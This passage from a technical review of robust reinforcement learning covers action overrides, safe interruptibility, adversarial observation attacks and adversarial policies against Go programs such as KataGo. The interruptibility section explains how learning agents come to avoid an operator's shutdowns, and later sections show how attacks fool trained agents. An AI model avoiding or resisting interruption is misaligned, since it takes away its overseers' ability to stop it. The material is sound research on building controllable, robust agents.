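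The puddle world offers more routes, and there Q(κ) did best at every level of attack. Even at a level of 0.001, it took a path that was as short as Q-learning's but further from the puddles. This was possible because Q-learning does not favor either of two equally short paths.

A designer will rarely know κ exactly, so Klima and colleagues also trained with κ = 0.1 and tested at other rates of attack. The κ rules still outperformed the others in most cases, though on the cliff they did about as well as Sarsa. The tested rates were all around 0.1, so the results show that the rules tolerate moderate errors in κ, but not how they would perform if the true rate were 0.001.

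### Replacing the action or blending it

In the same year, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, reached Gaskett's rule by another route. They began with a game between an agent and an adversary, and defined two versions of it. In both, a number α between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's influence. (It is not the learning rate.)

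In the replacement model, the adversary's action takes the place of the agent's with probability α. In the blending model, the machine always executes a mixture:

executed action = (1 − α) × agent's action + α × adversary's action

Suppose the agent steers 10 degrees right, the adversary steers 30 degrees left, and α is 0.1. Under replacement, the car turns 10 degrees right nine times in ten and 30 degrees left otherwise. Under blending, it turns 6 degrees right every time. Tessler and colleagues compare replacement to a sudden push, and blending to a constant force or an error in the robot's weight.

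In the replacement model, only one player's action takes effect at each step. Neither player's best choice depends on what the other does at that step, so the game's Bellman equation splits into two parts:

V(s) = (1 − α) max_a [ R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ] + α min_a [ R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

Both brackets contain the value of executing action a and then continuing the game, which is Q(s,a). With a finite set of actions, the equation therefore says that

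V(s) = (1 − α) max_a Q(s,a) + α min_a Q(s,a)

Putting this expression for V(s′) back into the definition of Q gives

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [ (1 − α) max_a′ Q(s′,a′) + α min_a′ Q(s′,a′) ]

This is the equation for Gaskett's β-pessimistic Q-learning, with α in place of β. It has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the two methods end with the same action values and the same greedy policy. Tessler and colleagues do not cite Gaskett.

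They also proved that the replacement model is a robust MDP. Its uncertainty set contains every model in which an action has its normal effect with probability 1 − α and the effect of some other action with probability α. García and Fernández had listed Gaskett's rule among methods for random outcomes, but the proof shows that it belongs with methods for a wrong model when the only suspected error is faulty control. The set resembles a contamination set, except that the adversary can send the agent only to states that one of the agent's own actions could reach.

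In the replacement model a deterministic policy is always good enough, but in the blending model the best policy may have to be random, as in rock, paper, scissors, because both players affect the same action. Suppose an action a between −1 and 1 gives a reward of a², and α is 0.1. If the agent always picks 1, the adversary picks −1, and the executed action of 0.8 earns 0.64. If the agent picks 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary cannot tell which way to pull, so its best choice is 0 and the agent earns 0.81.

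### Results with simulated robots

To apply the idea to motors with a continuous range of torques, Tessler and colleagues trained one neural network to propose the best action and another to propose the worst. They built the method on DDPG, and in the replacement model its critic learns from the target

r + γ [ (1 − α) Q(s′, agent's action) + α Q(s′, adversary's action) ]

They tuned the settings on a hopping robot, with five random seeds for each configuration and 100 test attempts per seed. The tests had no adversary but used body masses that were absent from training. The replacement model worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The blending model was often competitive, but small changes in its settings could alter the results radically.

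An α of 0.1 would be disastrous on the ledge from the discussion of Gaskett's rule, where one wrong step is fatal. A hopping robot makes many small decisions and can probably recover from most single mistakes, so it tolerates a much higher α.

Tessler and colleagues then used α = 0.1 on other simulated robots without further tuning. In most tasks, both models did better than ordinary DDPG when the mass changed or random actions replaced some of the agent's. They also did better with no disturbance. But on the pole-balancing task, the replacement model did worse than DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings chosen for the hopper gave the adversary too much power there.

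In a further experiment on the hopper, the agent learned from the same cautious target, but the adversary no longer interfered with its actions during training. Most of the gain remained with the blending model, but with the replacement model it depended on both the cautious target and the interference. Gaskett's rule and Q(κ) supply only the target, so the replacement model's good results support them less than one would expect from the shared equation. Part of the benefit may have come from extra exploration, as with RARL.

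Other researchers have had less success with the method. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested the replacement model in some of its comparisons and found that it lacked robustness.

### Small errors at every step

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, limit the size of the override instead of its frequency. At every step, an adversary may add an error x to the action, but no part of x may exceed a limit c. The value of a policy π under the worst errors satisfies

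Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) min over |x| ≤ c of E[ Q(s′, a′ + x) ]

where the agent's policy π chooses a′. Gaskett's agent expects to lose control completely but rarely, while this one expects to be slightly off target all the time. The minimum is over actions close to the one it chose, so a violent swing at full power counts only if the agent was already near full power.

The method gives the agent an ordinary critic and a cautious one, and uses the cautious critic, rather than a trained adversary, to search for the most harmful error. Each policy update balances the two critics with a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. If the critics would push the policy in conflicting directions, the algorithm removes the part of each push that opposes the other.

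Nie and colleagues added this to PPO and TD3, a successor to DDPG. They compared the TD3 version, OA-TD3, with plain TD3 and the better of Tessler and colleagues' two models. The table gives average returns over at least ten seeds, first without errors and then under the strongest attack.

| Task | TD3 | Better 2019 model | OA-TD3 | TD3, attacked | Better 2019 model, attacked | OA-TD3, attacked |
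|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 5,548 | 705 | 6,228 | 719 | 56 | 2,853 |
| Walker | 3,953 | 2,616 | 4,725 | 740 | 1,070 | 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 | 2,865 | 3,618 | 621 | 806 | 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 | 1,461 | 12,088 | 2,941 | 676 | 3,228 |

The 2019 models' returns were 87 per cent lower than TD3's on the ant and 85 per cent lower on HalfCheetah, even when nothing disturbed the robot. Tessler and colleagues had found a far smaller loss from caution. They compared their models with DDPG, which may explain part of the difference. The attack in this table is also a small constant error, which the replacement model was not meant to resist.

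OA-TD3 did not have this drawback, and did better than TD3 on all four tasks when there were no errors. Its advantage under the strongest attack is less certain. It was clearly ahead of plain TD3 only on the ant, and on the other three tasks its lead over the best alternative was smaller than the standard errors. The evidence is stronger for the PPO version, which scored 2,575 on the hopper under the strongest attack, against 1,852 for the next best method.

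*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that learns under the replacement model from close to the smallest possible amount of experience, for tasks small enough to store the values in a table. Allowing for overrides therefore need not make learning much slower.

Recent work on robots tests a wider range of faults. *RobustVLA* (2025) covers models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. It tests five kinds of action error, including a fixed offset in every command, which resembles blending, and sudden jumps to extreme values, which resemble replacement. Another paper with the same short title, *RobustVLA* (2025), reports that further training with reinforcement learning made such a model more resilient to faulty actions.

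How the overrides are spread across cooperating agents also matters. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes a small chance of failure in every agent from a large chance in a single one. The substitute actions may be random, the worst according to the current value estimates, or chosen by a trained adversary.

Two studies apply the same mixtures to people. In *Neetyabhas* (2026), a simulated government sets public health policy, and the blended adversary stands for citizens who break a lockdown or refuse vaccination. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) applies the replacement model to the patient's response instead of to actions. Each month an adversary proposes one of 32 models of how the patient will react. The patient follows it with probability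 ρ and otherwise follows a model drawn at random. The minimum is then over models, and ρ limits its weight as β does in Gaskett's rule.

### Which learning rules allow for overrides

All these methods assume that the agent should prepare for overrides. Langlois and Everitt asked what common learning rules do when overrides occur during training. Their Modified-Action Markov Decision Process, or MAMDP, adds one function to an MDP, P_A(a|π,s), which gives the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function may depend on the whole policy, so it can describe a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the agent act. *Discovering Agents* (2022) later redrew the model's causal diagram to make clear that the agent sees the state, but not the override, before it decides.

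Several definitions of the best policy agree in an ordinary MDP but not in a MAMDP. Q-learning is designed to solve the Bellman equation for the best possible policy. P_A does not appear in that equation, so the solution is the same as if overrides never happened. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning converges to this solution if each update changes the value of the executed action and every action keeps occurring in every state.

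An algorithm that directly maximises observed reward looks for the policy with the highest

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], where each action follows P_A(a|π,s)

Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and favour those that earn the most reward. Each variant's result takes every override into account.

Sarsa can go either way, because its target needs a next action:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) Σ_a′ μ(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′)

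If μ is the agent's own policy, the rule is "virtual Sarsa", which reaches the same values as Q-learning once exploration fades. If μ is P_A, the rule is "empirical Sarsa", which uses the next action that the environment actually received. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one, because Q(s,a) is the value of a once it takes effect. Gaskett's rule also leaves out overrides at the current step. This omission does no harm in the replacement model, where the agent's choice doesn't affect whether an override occurs or what it does. When overrides do depend on the policy, empirical Sarsa can fail to find the best policy, and its equations may have no solution.

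| Rule | Value of the next state | Overrides in the learned values |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best action | None |
| Virtual Sarsa | Average over the agent's own choices | None |
| Empirical Sarsa | Average over executed actions | Those in training, at their actual rate |
| Gaskett's rule, Q(κ) and the replacement model | (1 − κ) × best + κ × worst | The worst action, at a rate the designer sets |
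| General κ-operator | Weighted average over controllers | Any that the designer lists |
| OA-TD3's cautious critic | Worst action near the agent's choice | A limited error at every step |

### Safe interruptibility

Q-learning's values leave out overrides, which is a fault for an engineer with an unreliable motor but can be an advantage for an operator with a stop button. An agent that counts interruptions can earn more by avoiding them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 1 point for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting one indoors. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, the operator shuts it down and brings it in. Trips outside then earn 0.5 on average, so an agent that counts the interruptions comes to prefer sorting, although the designer considers the outdoor work more important.

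Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of an event in the environment:

executed policy(a|s) = θ I(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a|s)

Here π_INT is the policy that the operator imposes, such as stopping all movement, I(s) measures how much state s warrants an interruption, and θ caps the probability that the interruption takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up with a policy that would be optimal without further interruptions.

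They proved that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa does not. Under interruptions, Sarsa's values converge to the solution of

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [ θI(s′) E_INT[Q(s′,a′)] + (1 − θI(s′)) max_a′ Q(s′,a′) ]

where E_INT averages over the operator's actions. This is the κ-operator, with the operator as the second controller and θI(s′) as the probability of a takeover. Klima and colleagues built into their agent, as protection, the very dependence that Orseau and Armstrong wanted to remove. The remedy for Sarsa is a small one. "Safe Sarsa" draws the next action in its target from the agent's own policy, as virtual Sarsa does.

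The guarantee requires interruptions to fail sometimes. If they always took effect in some state, the agent could never try its other actions there, so θ has to start below 1 and rise gradually. Orseau and Armstrong prove that one sufficient schedule is θ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state and c is at most 1. With c = 1, the stop button fails one time in ten after 100 visits and one time in a hundred after 10,000. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows the agent's exploration.

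Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result, one that holds on average over time, for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the idea to several agents learning at once. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy could easily be made safe. Langlois and Everitt's analysis suggests that those that simply maximise observed reward are not safe without modification.

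### Faults and interruptions in the same data

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms on two small grids, with 15 training runs on each. On one grid, the agent passes a bottle of whisky. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards random actions often replace the agent's own, which makes the goal harder to reach. On the other, a supervisor may interrupt the agent. A designer would want the agent to avoid the whisky and accept the interruption.

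| Algorithm | Avoided the whisky | Accepted interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Every algorithm got one task right and the other wrong. This overall pattern follows from the equations, because each algorithm either allows for overrides or doesn't, whatever their cause. Some virtual Sarsa runs switched between strategies late in training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

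The data may not show the cause either. Suppose a robot chooses "forward" ten times. Nine times it moves to a state worth 10 points, and once it stays where it is, which is worth nothing. The record looks the same whether a motor jammed or an operator held the robot back. If the designer records the failure under the chosen action, "forward", Q-learning gives "forward" a value of 9. Recording it under the executed action, "stay", leaves the value of "forward" at 10.

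Langlois and Everitt let the designer make this choice for each kind of event. Faults are treated as part of the environment, so the agent learns to allow for them. Interruptions are treated as changes to the agent's action, so it does not learn to allow for them. This requires someone to label the events correctly, but some events fit both labels. An automatic cut-off that stops an overheating motor, for instance, is an interruption caused by a fault. The method also fails if the override depends on the agent's whole policy rather than just the action it chose, because no transition probability can represent that.

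The κ-operator also lets the designer separate the two by listing faulty motors among the possible controllers and leaving out the human operator. Mistakes in the list matter more when the probabilities vary by state. If κ is constant, the agent can prepare for the effects of an override but cannot make one less likely. If κ is higher on wet tiles than on carpet, the agent also learns to prefer carpet. This is sensible if the robot skids on wet tiles, but wrong if κ is higher there because human operators stopped the robot to protect passers-by.

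Some legitimate interruptions do call for planning. Orseau and Armstrong gave the example of an agent that an operator stops for an hour at two o'clock every night. The agent should not resist, but it should arrange its work so that the pause does little damage. An agent that learns as if interruptions never happen cannot do this, and Orseau and Armstrong thought the problem might need a completely different solution.

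## False observations and hostile opponents, 2017 to 2026

An agent can fail because it acts on a false observation, even when nothing overrides its actions and the environment behaves exactly as it did in training. If a satellite receiver reports that a car is two metres to the left of its true position, a policy that would drive perfectly if the report were correct may steer the car into a wall.

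Attacks that falsify the observations of deep agents date from 2017. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) recount in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that Huang and colleagues attacked agents playing Atari games with a method from image recognition, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most disturbs a network's output. Other teams then attacked only at selected moments, or developed an attack on one network and used it against another. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, altering each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range lowered a standard deep Q-network's score at Pong from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst.

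### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues gave the problem a formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. For each true state s, a set B(s) lists the permitted observations, such as every position within two metres of the true one. An adversary ν picks one of them, ν(s), and the agent chooses its action from π(a|ν(s)). The reward and the next state still depend on the true s. For a fixed policy, the value under the worst adversary satisfies

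V(s) = min over x in B(s) of Σ_a π(a|x) Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ]

The minimum is over the observations the agent might receive, whereas in a robust MDP it is over models and in minimax-Q it is over an opponent's moves.

Applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges, so a designer can work out how badly a given policy could do. Choosing a policy is harder, because there may be none that is best in every state. Suppose a task has two states and lasts one step. The agent earns 1 point for going left in state L or right in state R, and the adversary can make either state look like the other. A policy that acts on its observation as if it were true earns 0 in both states. "Always left" earns 1 in L and 0 in R, "always right" does the reverse, and a coin toss earns 0.5 on average in both. No policy is best in both states, and no deterministic policy does at least as well as the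 coin toss in both. Zhang and colleagues proved both points with a three-state example.

### Smoothing the policy

A false observation has the same effect as a switch to a different policy, so the mathematics that limits policy updates applies here too. Zhang and colleagues adapted the proof from *Constrained Policy Optimization* to show that the adversary can lower the value of any state by at most

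2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] × R_max × D

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and D is the largest total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities at a true state and at a permitted observation of it. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the multiplier is 19,802. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.01. Its main use is to suggest what to train for, which is a policy that hardly changes when the observation does.

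The training method searches B(s), the set of permitted observations, for the one that would change the agent's action most, and adds the size of that change to the training loss. A deep Q-network always takes its highest-rated action, so the method penalises it when a permitted observation would give another action the highest rating, or close to it.

Zhang and colleagues compared smoothing with a simpler defence, training the agent under attack. The table gives average returns for three simulated robots, without an attack and under the strongest of five attacks. The middle columns give results for an agent that was under attack for half of its training steps.

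| Robot | PPO | PPO, attacked | Trained under attack | Trained under attack, attacked | Smoothed PPO | Smoothed PPO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 174 | 42 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker | 4,620 | 914 | −11 | −12 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 234 | 98 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

Training under attack made the policies perform very badly, whereas smoothing did not reduce their returns in normal conditions. When the team repeated the training at least 15 times per robot, most smoothed agents again did better under attack than ordinary ones, though the smoothed hopper still lost more than half its return. The results also depend heavily on which attack is used. An older attack, which relies on a critic's value estimates, left the ordinary walker with 4,589 points, almost its full return. An attack that trains a new critic for the finished policy reduced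 it to 914.

Once the agent's policy is fixed, finding the best attack is a reinforcement learning problem. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses this fact to train an attacker and an agent alternately, which takes a lot of compute and can be unstable.

Smoothing also assumes that the same action is right in neighbouring states. This is reasonable when the error is one shade of grey in a pixel, but not when it is large enough for the agent to confuse safe ground with a drop. The smoothed Pong agent scored −20.8 in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) when perturbations were limited to 15/255 per pixel.

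### Keeping track of the possible true states

Sun and Zheng's agent treats an observation as a clue. It keeps a set M, its belief, of all the true states that are consistent with what it has seen and done. After each action it replaces M with every state the action could have led to, and after each observation it removes the states too far away to have produced it. Then it picks the action whose lowest value over the set is highest:

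action = the a that maximises [ min over m in M of Q(m,a) ]

Suppose a warehouse robot's sensor reports clear floor, but the error could be large enough that the robot is really at the edge of a loading bay. Its action values are:

| True state | Go forward | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Clear floor | 10 | 4 |
| Edge of the loading bay | −100 | 3 |

An ordinary agent trusts the sensor and goes forward to earn 10 points. The cautious agent compares the lowest value in each column, −100 for going forward and 3 for stopping, and stops. If the floor is clear, it scores 6 points less than it would have by going forward. An agent that knew the odds and maximised its average return would stop only if the chance of being at the edge exceeded 5.5 per cent.

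The agent can avoid this loss in performance by using its history. If the robot was certainly three metres from the edge a moment ago and moves at most one metre per step, it cannot be at the edge now. The belief then contains only the clear floor, and the robot goes forward.

Sun and Zheng put the same caution into the learning target:

r + γ max_a′ min over m in M′ of Q(m,a′)

where M′ is the belief at the next step. This has the shape of the other pessimistic targets, but the minimum is over true states, whereas Gaskett's is over the agent's next actions. The values may never settle. Sun and Zheng could still bound the eventual gap between the agent's values and the best values without an attack, for a version that knows the model and under smoothness assumptions. The bound grows in proportion to the permitted error.

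Computing exact beliefs is impractical in large tasks, so Sun and Zheng approximated them with a recurrent neural network or, for Atari images, with a diffusion model that removes the attacker's noise. In a continuous grid with a gold square and a bomb, their agent scored 176 under a strong attack, compared with −53 for an ordinary deep Q-network and −100 for a smoothed one. At Pong, it scored 19.7 under attack with the 15/255 limit. Without an attack, it scored 19.9 instead of 21.

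They also tested the parts separately, over ten episodes each. On the grid, the agent scored −71 with caution but no belief and 45.7 with a belief but no caution, so it needed both. At Pong, under a different attack, the diffusion model that cleans up the image scored 18.8 alone and the full method scored 19.3, so the other parts added little.

### Pessimism in learning or in acting

The 2024 method is pessimistic both when it learns and when it acts. Acting pessimistically adds computation to every move, because the agent has to search its belief first. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested whether pessimistic learning is enough on its own, which would let a designer drop the search after training.

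They trained two sets of action values, one with the pessimistic target and the other with the ordinary Q-learning target. In both cases, the agents were under attack and acted cautiously during training. They then tested each set twice, once acting cautiously, with the search, and once acting greedily, treating the observation as correct.

The main experiment used a grid of 25 squares, where each step loses 1 point, gold earns 10 and a bomb loses 10. The attacker can report any square next to the true one. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so an attacker does most harm by making the agent wander. Venkatesh and colleagues trained 21 attackers and repeated the test with 500 random seeds. In the table, "own attackers" are three trained against the same combination of values and way of acting. Those facing a cautious agent could also see its belief. The last column takes the worst result for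 each seed across the 21 attackers and no attack.

| Learning target | Way of acting | No attack | Own attackers | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attack in training | Greedy | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Ordinary, attacked in training | Greedy | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| Ordinary, attacked in training | Cautious | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | Cautious | −687 | −435 | −744 |

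Most of the robustness comes from cautious acting. In the worst case, it beat greedy acting on 90 per cent of seeds with the pessimistic values and on 76 per cent with the ordinary ones. The pessimistic target helped less. It beat the ordinary target on 65 per cent of seeds when the agent acted cautiously, and gave no protection when the agent acted greedily.

On this grid, the cautious agent with pessimistic values did far worse than an ordinary Q-learning agent when there was no attack, losing 695 more points. It reached the 1,000-step limit in 70 per cent of those episodes, because its belief still included between three and four squares on average and one of them was often close to the bomb. When each agent faced its own attackers, the cautious one lost 177 fewer points, so it would be the better choice only if attackers were present in at least about four episodes out of five. With ordinary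 values, cautious acting did slightly worse than greedy acting when each faced its own attackers, which is a further reason to doubt the cautious approach.

Caution worked better in the other two environments. On a continuous version of the grid, with five seeds, acting cautiously on the ordinary values raised the score under a search-based attack from −17.0 to 1.9 and lowered the score without an attack only from 4.6 to 4.4. The pessimistic target brought no measurable gain. The cautious agent again needed its history. In the ten-seed comparison, a cautious agent with no memory scored −26 under this attack, while ordinary Q-learning scored −21.

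In CartPole, an agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps. Venkatesh and colleagues applied the cautious rule to an ordinary network without retraining it. The cautious rule kept the full score of 500 under both random noise and a search-based attack, while greedy acting averaged 291 and 300 respectively. After fine-tuning with the pessimistic target, the averages were slightly lower, at 484 and 459. But when the permitted error doubled and the attacker applied the most harmful constant error to the pole's sensors, the cautious rule averaged only 140 over two seeds.

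Acting cautiously took 2 to 34 times as long per decision, but even the slowest took about a thousandth of a second. In the continuous tasks, the agent knew the exact equations of motion, which guaranteed that its belief contained the true state. A real robot with an imperfect model would not have that guarantee.

The result does not apply to Gaskett's rule, because only the target can account for a loss of control at later steps. A false observation causes harm when the agent chooses an action, because a greedy agent then uses accurate values for a state it is not in.

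### Opponents that win by confusing the agent

Most attackers cannot edit what an agent sees. A pedestrian, for example, has no access to a car's camera feed but can choose where to stand. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an opponent's behaviour alone could mislead an agent.

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against versions of its opponent that learn alongside it. They froze each victim's policy, which turns the game into an ordinary MDP for the attacker, and trained an attacker against it with PPO. Training took 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train the victims.

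In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of games, while an attacker playing as the blocker won 86 per cent without ever standing up. The attacker lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of games against this attacker but did worse against the normal blocker. The attacker was therefore winning by influencing what the runner saw. Strange behaviour alone did not explain its success, because blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games.

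The attack was less reliable elsewhere. In sumo wrestling between humanoid robots, where a player who falls loses, the attackers beat one victim easily but did worse than normal opponents against two others. The attackers also did poorly against four-legged robots, perhaps because they could control fewer of the numbers the victim observes.

Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. But when Gleave and colleagues trained a new attacker against the improved runner, the new attacker won at least as often as the first originally had, this time by tripping the runner up.

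### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this possibility on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

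Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. A simple rule about when KataGo should pass stopped the attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the patched program. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays far above human level, and 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits. Training the attacker took 14 per cent as much computing power as training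 KataGo.

The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. Still, a Go expert on the team learned its strategy from its games and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time. People have since used the strategy against several other leading programs.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions that contain such rings. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a newer network at only 32 visits. After further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits.

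In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues examined later networks with this defence and tried two others. In the first, attacker and defender took turns improving over nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program.

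| Defence | New attack | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
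| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. All the other attacks in the table use rings. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online article about the research, KataGo's developer confirmed that the separately trained attack and the one on the transformer use them.

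The defences did make attacks harder, and so does more search. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the attack that won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits won 27 per cent at 65,536. But the final attacker in the nine-round experiment needed only 26 per cent of the computing power that went into the defender.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more favourable result in *ResTNet* for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring, the existing cyclic attacker beat the mixed network in 24 per cent of games and a purely convolutional one in 70 per cent. Both networks were small and had learned from human games, and no attacker trained against the mixed one. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack is easy, so this test does not show whether the mixed network would withstand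 an attacker trained to beat it. The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024. KataGo's training has continued since, so the win rates may not apply to the networks of 2026.

### Why strong average play was not enough

KataGo beats top professionals at Go but loses to a program that amateurs can beat, even though Go should favour robustness. An attacker can only place stones or pass, and the game is purely competitive, so a perfect player would lose nothing by being safe against every opponent. KataGo's average performance depends on the opponents it meets, and in self-play those were almost all versions of itself, none of which built rings and exploited them. Idealised self-play would reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, much like the one minimax-Q seeks, but real training stops well short of it.

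Attackers had considerable advantages in these experiments, since they could query the victim's network as often as they liked and the victim never learned from its defeats. Query access is not essential, because people have beaten programs whose networks they could not query. Designers often choose to stop a model from learning. Gleave and colleagues point out that engineers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the defender keep learning while attackers probe it, or training it against a far more varied population of opponents. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

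## Weather, demand and other outside conditions in deployment, 2018 to 2026

The attackers that beat KataGo searched for its weaknesses. Weather, road traffic and customer demand can also ruin an agent's results, but they change in the same way whatever the agent does. A designer can therefore subtract their effect from the reward, or replay a recording of them to test a new policy.

### Splitting the state

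Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, began with the example of a mobile phone network. The share of customers with a slow connection depends on both the network's settings and the number of people using it. If service improves after the agent tries a new setting, the cause may be the setting or a drop in use.

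They split the state into an exogenous part x, such as the weather, and a part e that the agent can influence. The split is valid if the transition probabilities factor as

P(e′,x′|e,x,a) = P(x′|x) P(e′|e,x,a)

The next x depends only on the current x, while the next e may depend on everything. They split the reward in a similar way:

r = r_exo(x) + r_end(e,x,a)

The value of a state under the best policy is then V_exo(x) + V_end(e,x). V_exo(x) is the same for every policy, so any policy that is best for r_end alone is also best for the full reward. The agent still has to observe x. For example, a heating controller is not rewarded for a warm day, but it needs the outdoor temperature to decide how much to heat.

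The condition on the reward is fairly loose because r_end may also depend on x. For example, an electricity bill is price times consumption, which cannot be split into a price part plus a consumption part, but the whole bill can stay in r_end. The designer then has nothing to subtract, so separating the reward brings no benefit.

Whether x is exogenous matters more than how accurately r_exo is estimated. If x is exogenous, a designer can subtract any function of it from the reward, even a poor estimate of r_exo, without changing the best policy. But if the agent can influence x, the subtraction removes rewards that the agent should learn from. For example, if the designer of a heating controller treats indoor humidity as weather and subtracts its effect on comfort, the controller gets no reward for keeping the rooms dry.

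The result also depends on the agent maximising expected return. Suppose a café must choose between putting out heaters and parasols before it knows the weather, and sunshine adds 10 points whichever it chooses.

| Choice | Sun, without the extra 10 | Rain | Worst case without the extra 10 | Worst case with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaters | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Parasols | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The extra points raise both averages equally, whatever the chance of sun, but they change which choice has the better worst case. With the full reward, rain is the worst weather for both choices, and heaters do better in it. Without the extra points, sun is the worst weather for heaters, and parasols have the better worst case. A designer who compares choices by their worst case therefore cannot safely remove the exogenous reward first.

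### How much data the subtraction saves

Suppose the part of the return that depends on the agent has variance 1, and independent weather adds variance 24. The standard error of the average return over n episodes is √(variance/n). Reducing it to 0.1 takes 25/0.01 = 2,500 episodes with the full reward, but only 1/0.01 = 100 if the designer subtracts the weather's part.

The saving is not guaranteed. Dietterich and colleagues proved that subtraction lowers the variance only if

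Var(exogenous return) > −2 Cov(exogenous return, remaining return)

The condition fails when the exogenous return and the remaining return tend to cancel out. If the remaining return has a variance of 1, the exogenous return has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is −0.4, the full return has a variance of 1 + 0.25 − 0.8 = 0.45. Subtracting the exogenous return raises the variance to 1, so the agent needs more than twice as many episodes.

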